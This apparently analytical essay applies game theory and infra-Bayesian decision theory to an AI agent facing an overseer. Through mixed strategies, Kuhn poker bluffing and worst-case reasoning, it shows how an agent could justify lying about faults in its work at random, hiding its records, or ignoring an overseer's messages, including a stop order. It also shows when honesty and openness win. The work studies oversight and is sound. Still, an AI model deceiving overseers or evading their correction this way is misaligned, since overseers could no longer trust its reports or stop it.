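In the game of matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails and reveal their choices together. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. An opponent who knows the matcher's choice picks the opposite, so any fixed choice guarantees only −1. The matcher can instead use a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice to chance. If the matcher picks heads with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p − 1 when the opponent picks heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent picks tails. The lower of the two is highest at p = ½, where both are 0.

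John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has a best guaranteed payoff of this kind:

max over x of min over y of P(x, y) = min over y of max over x of P(x, y)

Here x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, and P is the expected payoff to the player who picks x. The left side is what that player can guarantee if the opponent learns x before picking y. The right side is what the player can guarantee after learning y. In matching pennies both sides are 0, but they would be −1 and 1 if the players couldn't randomise. A player with the best mixed strategy can therefore announce it in advance and lose nothing, as long as the opponent doesn't see which move it produces before choosing.

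Kosoy points out that choosing under a credal set has the same mathematical structure as playing against an adversary, so a random choice can have a better worst case than any fixed one. A Bayesian never gains by randomizing, because the expected value of a random choice is an average of the options' expected values and can't exceed the largest of them. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard imagines a driver who wants to skip a stop sign at an empty intersection but worries that a patrol officer may be watching. On the usual Bayesian view, the driver may flip a coin only if skipping and stopping have the same expected value.

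### Bluffing in three-card poker

Poker adds private information. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Kuhn reduced the game to two players and three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one unit and draws a card. The opener bets one more unit or passes, and then the responder has the same choice. If the opener passed and the responder bet, the opener gets another turn. A player who passes after a bet folds and loses the original unit. Otherwise the higher card wins.

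Nobody should call a bet with a 1 or fold a 3. Kuhn worked out how often the players should make the less obvious moves:

| Situation | Best play |
|---|---|
| Responder holds 1 after a pass | Bet (a bluff) one time in three |
| Responder holds 2 after a bet | Call one time in three |
| Opener holds 3 on the first turn | Bet with any probability γ |
| Opener holds 1 on the first turn | Bet (a bluff) with probability γ/3 |
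| Opener holds 2, has passed and faces a bet | Call with probability γ/3 + 1/3 |

If both play this way, the opener loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand.

The responder's bluffing rate is the one that makes an opener holding a 2 indifferent between folding and calling. After a pass, the responder always bets when holding a 3 and bets with probability ξ when holding a 1. The opener loses 1 by folding. Calling loses 2 against a 3, one unit worse than folding, and wins 2 against a 1, three units better. The responder is equally likely to have been dealt either card, so calling is better when 3ξ is above 1, folding is better when it is below 1, and the two are equally good when ξ is one third.

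Kuhn's payoff table implies that if the responder could never bluff, the opener would win an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand instead of losing that amount. Being able to bluff is therefore worth 1/9 of a unit per hand to the responder, even against an opener who knows exactly how often the responder bluffs.

Bluffing helps only if the players have private information and opposed interests. If the cards were face up, the opener would call every bet made with a 1, and the bluffer would lose two units instead of one. If the players were partners who pooled their winnings, neither could gain by misleading the other.

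The bluffing rate also depends on the size of the bet. With an ante of a and a bet of b, the calculation above gives a rate of b/(2a + b). This rises from one third towards one half as the bet grows from one ante to two, because a mistaken call costs the opener more. Once the bet is more than twice the ante, the risk of being called is too great and neither player bluffs.

### What an agent can hide from Murphy

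A player can conceal information without randomizing. In one of the opener's best strategies, γ is 0 and the opener passes on the first turn with every card, so the pass reveals nothing about the card. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player relies on chance and has only the result of the coin flip to hide.

Murphy knows the agent's policy, including how often it bluffs. That knowledge alone wouldn't hurt a poker player, but Murphy may in effect know the agent's card as well, because he picks a distribution over everything the law leaves open. Unless the law forbids it, he can make the opponent call exactly when the agent is bluffing. A responder whose law allows this values bluffing with a 1 at −2 and passing at −1, so it passes.

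An agent can gain from a bluff only if, under its law, the opponent's decisions can't depend on a card she hasn't seen. Likewise, hiding information from an overseer helps the agent only if its law describes her as having limited information, as real overseers usually do. Planning against Murphy does not by itself give the agent a reason to hide anything.

### Two possible overseers

Randomness can help against Murphy if he has to choose before the random outcome is known. In a constructed example, an agent has found a fault in its work and can either admit it or report that all is well. A single law allows both a harsh overseer, who punishes admissions and never audits, and a watchful one, who forgives admissions and always audits.

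| Plan | Harsh overseer | Watchful overseer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always admit | −6 | 4 | −6 |
| Always lie | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Lie one time in three | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

If the agent lies with probability r, it expects −6 + 16r from the harsh overseer and 4 − 14r from the watchful one. The agent's best guarantee comes at r = 1/3, where the two are equal. An overseer could no longer assume that this agent's reports are true. If the agent's work is faulty half the time, a quarter of its all-clear reports are false.

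Randomising would not have helped the agent in the earlier audit example, because the overseer who audited most could also be the one who punished admissions most, which made her the worst case for both reports. Randomising helps only if no single overseer is the worst case for everything the agent might do. It also doesn't help if the designer makes the two overseers separate laws with equal weight. Admitting is then worth −1 on average and lying is worth 0, so the agent always lies.

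Now suppose that Murphy can pick the overseer after the coin lands. Every admission then meets the harsh overseer and every lie meets the watchful one, so lying with probability r guarantees

−6(1 − r) − 10r = −6 − 4r

This is highest when r is 0, so the agent always admits the fault. Real overseers often move last, since they read a report before deciding how to respond. An agent that thinks its overseer might punish any admission and audit any all-clear has no reason to randomize its reports.

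An adversary that moves last doesn't always make the agent honest. When the adversary moves last, the agent gains nothing by randomizing, so it chooses the report with the better worst case. If the harsh overseer's punishment left the agent with −12 instead of −6, the agent would always lie, because the worst case of lying is only −10. If the adversary had to commit first, the agent would lie only four times in nine.

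Whether the adversary sees the result of a random draw before choosing depends on how the designer describes the problem. In Kosoy and Pathak's learning problems, the adversary picks the distribution of outcomes after seeing what the learner does, so randomising within a round doesn't help, and their simplest learner never does it. But the designer can also treat "lie with probability one third" as a single action, an option Kosoy notes for random decisions in general. The adversary then sees the probability but not the result of the draw.

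### The dispute over Raiffa's coin

Economists have argued about the same question of timing since 1961, when Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg. Raiffa argued that nobody has a reason to pay more for a bet on the known urn, because a person can use the hedge described earlier, betting on red if a fair coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems with this argument, one of which is that people can evaluate the coin toss in two ways. Someone who considers each colour of ball in turn sees an even chance of winning whichever colour it is, so the toss removes the uncertainty. Someone who considers each side of the coin in turn sees an ambiguous bet on red after heads and an ambiguous bet on black after tails, so the toss doesn't help. Saito regards both views as legitimate and says the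 second makes more sense to someone who thinks of the ball's colour as settled after the toss.

Raiffa's argument also works only if the person can choose the colour, which some of Ellsberg's questions didn't allow, and then follows the coin toss. Someone who slightly prefers red may not go through with a bet on black.

Saito represents the disagreement over timing by a number δ between 0 and 1, which measures how far a person believes that the coin removes the uncertainty. The value of a random plan is

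δ × (worst case of the mixture) + (1 − δ) × (average of the separate worst cases)

For the agent with two possible overseers, lying one time in three is worth −0.67 by the first measure and −7.33 by the second. When δ is above 0.2, the average of these values, with weight δ on the first and 1 − δ on the second, is better than the −6 from always admitting. If δ is the chance that the overseer can't respond to the coin, the agent will still lie at random when it thinks she probably can, provided it puts that probability below 0.8.

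Some people may dislike the coin. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, describe someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and can bet on the temperature in either city reaching 20°C. If a coin tossed beforehand picks the city, the bet is still ambiguous, and the payoff now depends on two unfamiliar places instead of one. Their model predicts that this person would rather pick a city directly. It also predicts that the same person may welcome a coin tossed after the temperatures are settled, because that coin evens out the payoff between warm and cold days. When they reverse one part of the model, it predicts that the person likes the earlier toss.

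When an agent has an overseer, the right view of the coin is less a matter of taste. The agent's law should reflect whether the overseer's response can actually depend on the report that the coin selects.

Saito's point about following through matters for the agent too. Suppose the coin lands on lying. If the agent then compares the two reports afresh by their worst cases, −10 for lying and −6 for admitting, it ignores the coin and admits the fault. The infra-Bayesian agent follows the coin, because its update keeps what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed on admitting. That contribution is ⅔ × (−6) = −4 with the harsh overseer and ⅔ × 4 = 2.67 with the watchful one.

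| After the coin says "lie" | Harsh overseer | Watchful overseer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | ⅓ × 10 − 4 = −0.67 | ⅓ × (−10) + 2.67 = −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Admit | ⅓ × (−6) − 4 = −6 | ⅓ × 4 + 2.67 = 4 | −6 |

The agent therefore tells the lie it planned. The same update rule kept the agent honest in the example of the reviewer and the note. The rule makes an agent stick to its plan, whether or not the plan is honest.

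### Learners that need a coin

Some learning algorithms have to randomise even when they have no information to conceal. Suppose a learner chooses between two options 1,000 times, and an opponent who knows its program sets the rewards before each choice. If the learner never randomises, the opponent can work out its next choice and assign a reward of 0 to that option and 1 to the other. The learner earns nothing, although one of the two options would have earned at least 500 if chosen every time. A learner that tossed a fair coin each round would have earned a total of 500 on average.

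Exp3, a standard algorithm for such problems, gives each option a weight and picks options at random, favouring those with more weight. Options that have yielded high rewards get more weight. To avoid underrating options it seldom tries, Exp3 divides each reward by the probability of picking the option that yielded it. Its total reward falls short of the best single option's by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The opponent may know all the weights and may react to past choices, but not to the current one.

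An infra-Bayesian agent with a short list of laws can learn in a similar way if each task starts afresh. It treats each law as an option, draws one at random and follows the best policy for that law until the task ends.

Such a learner could be a nuisance to an overseer. If an Exp3 agent chose between admitting faults and lying about them, it would probably still lie occasionally after the overseer had forgiven hundreds of admissions, because it picks at random and keeps some chance of picking options it no longer favours. These lies would not be hostile or part of a plan to mislead her. A designer could prevent them by leaving lying off the list of options.

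The designer could also judge the learner by a less demanding standard. Exp3 has to compete with the best single option in hindsight, while the learner in Kosoy's setting only has to match the payoff that the true law guarantees. If the law guaranteed nothing in the game above, the learner that earned 0 over 1,000 rounds would have no regret. Meeting this standard wouldn't require a coin, but it also wouldn't ensure that the learner earned the 500 it could have had.

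### Defences against a stronger adversary

Some readers of infra-Bayesian theory, including Ngo, have worried about adversaries who can outthink the agent. *Paranoia* describes how people defend themselves against such adversaries, and its sequel explains why the defences might work. According to Habryka, a stronger opponent who wants to steer someone has to learn enough about that person's inner workings to model them, use the model to predict what they will do, and then find inputs that reliably produce the desired behaviour. A person can interfere by cutting off inputs, hiding their workings or becoming unpredictable. Each of these has a downside if the supposed opponent is in fact a well-meaning overseer.

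Human institutions often cut off inputs. American courts keep much of the evidence from juries, partly so that lawyers can't mislead them. Early in the COVID pandemic, Habryka concluded that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had lied about masks and began ignoring nearly everything it said, though he assumed that many good scientists still worked there.

Suppose an agent gains 5 by acting on an honest message from its overseer and loses 20 by acting on a manipulative one. Ignoring her messages is better if more than a fifth of them are manipulative, so a maximin agent ignores them all if its law allows the manipulative share to exceed a fifth. If she is honest, the agent misses out on 5 per message. The overseer loses much more, because the agent also ignores her order to stop, which arrives through the same channel.

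Free information can't hurt an agent that plans everything in advance, so blocking a message helps only an agent whose reasoning the message could distort. One reader of the sequel suggested that such an agent could instead look at suspect information but let it influence only a few, carefully separated conclusions.

An agent that hides its workings deprives a benign overseer of the evidence she would use to trust it. In the computing cluster example, where access depends on the overseer's prediction, proper use is worth 10 and misuse is worth 13. Suppose she predicts correctly 95% of the time when the agent opens its records. An agent that plans proper use then expects 9.5. If the agent hides its records and she can only guess, it gets access half the time whatever it plans, so its best plan is misuse, with an expected value of 6.5. The agent therefore does better in this example by opening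 its records and planning proper use. A reader of the sequel raised a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, where the player has to keep its thinking easy to predict to get the money.

*Paranoia* cites Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory" as an example of unpredictability. Nixon planned to make North Vietnam believe that he might do anything to end the war. Being unpredictable may make an opponent more cautious or lead them to ease the pressure, but it makes a benign overseer more likely to restrict an agent.

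The agent may also be easier to predict than it thinks. A commenter on *Paranoia* observed that people who do whatever feels random can be more predictable to a clever opponent than to themselves. Habryka accepted this but thought genuine randomness is nearly always available in practice. An AI system may be worse off, because its random numbers often come from a generator on its overseer's computers. She can then know how the coin will land before the agent does. In the example with two overseers, an agent that took this into account would admit the fault.

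### When openness has the better worst case

*Paranoia* suggests that these defences become more tempting as opponents get smarter, but for secrecy this is true only up to a point. In another constructed example, an agent can open or hide its records, and a single law allows three kinds of overseer.

| Overseer | Records open | Records hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, fooled by secrecy | 2 | 5 |
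| Hostile, sees through secrecy | 2 | 1 |
| Benign, restricts whatever she can't inspect | 8 | 1 |

The maximin agent opens its records because doing so guarantees a payoff of 2, while hiding them guarantees only 1. Tossing a coin to decide doesn't help, because any chance of hiding lowers its payoff with the hostile overseer who can tell when records are hidden. If the law ruled out that overseer, an agent that could toss an unseen coin would hide its records 60% of the time and guarantee 3.8. If the law also ruled out the benign overseer, the agent would always hide them.

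Secrecy is therefore most useful against an opponent who is hostile but not very perceptive. Habryka recommends planning for the worst case against one who can predict everything. A reader added that erratic behaviour may be what such an opponent wants, and that it is safer to keep to a small set of familiar actions, much as a cautious maximin agent does when it has a tolerable default.

If a hostile reader of the agent's records could do enough damage to leave it with 0 instead of 2, secrecy would have a better worst case than openness. The overseer therefore has a reason to make openness safer for the agent by limiting what anyone, including herself, can do with the records. This fits the principle at the end of *Paranoia*: "Do not be the kind of actor that forces other people to be paranoid".

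She could also bring in a third party. Habryka concedes that the model of a stronger opponent excludes friendly third parties such as auditors, who are among the best protections against deception. Suppose an independent auditor reads the agent's records and tells the overseer only whether they are in order. A benign overseer learns most of what she needs, while a hostile one learns little she can exploit. If the agent then got 4 under either hostile overseer and 7 under the benign one, it would be guaranteed 4, which is more than it could guarantee by opening its records to the overseer or by hiding them.
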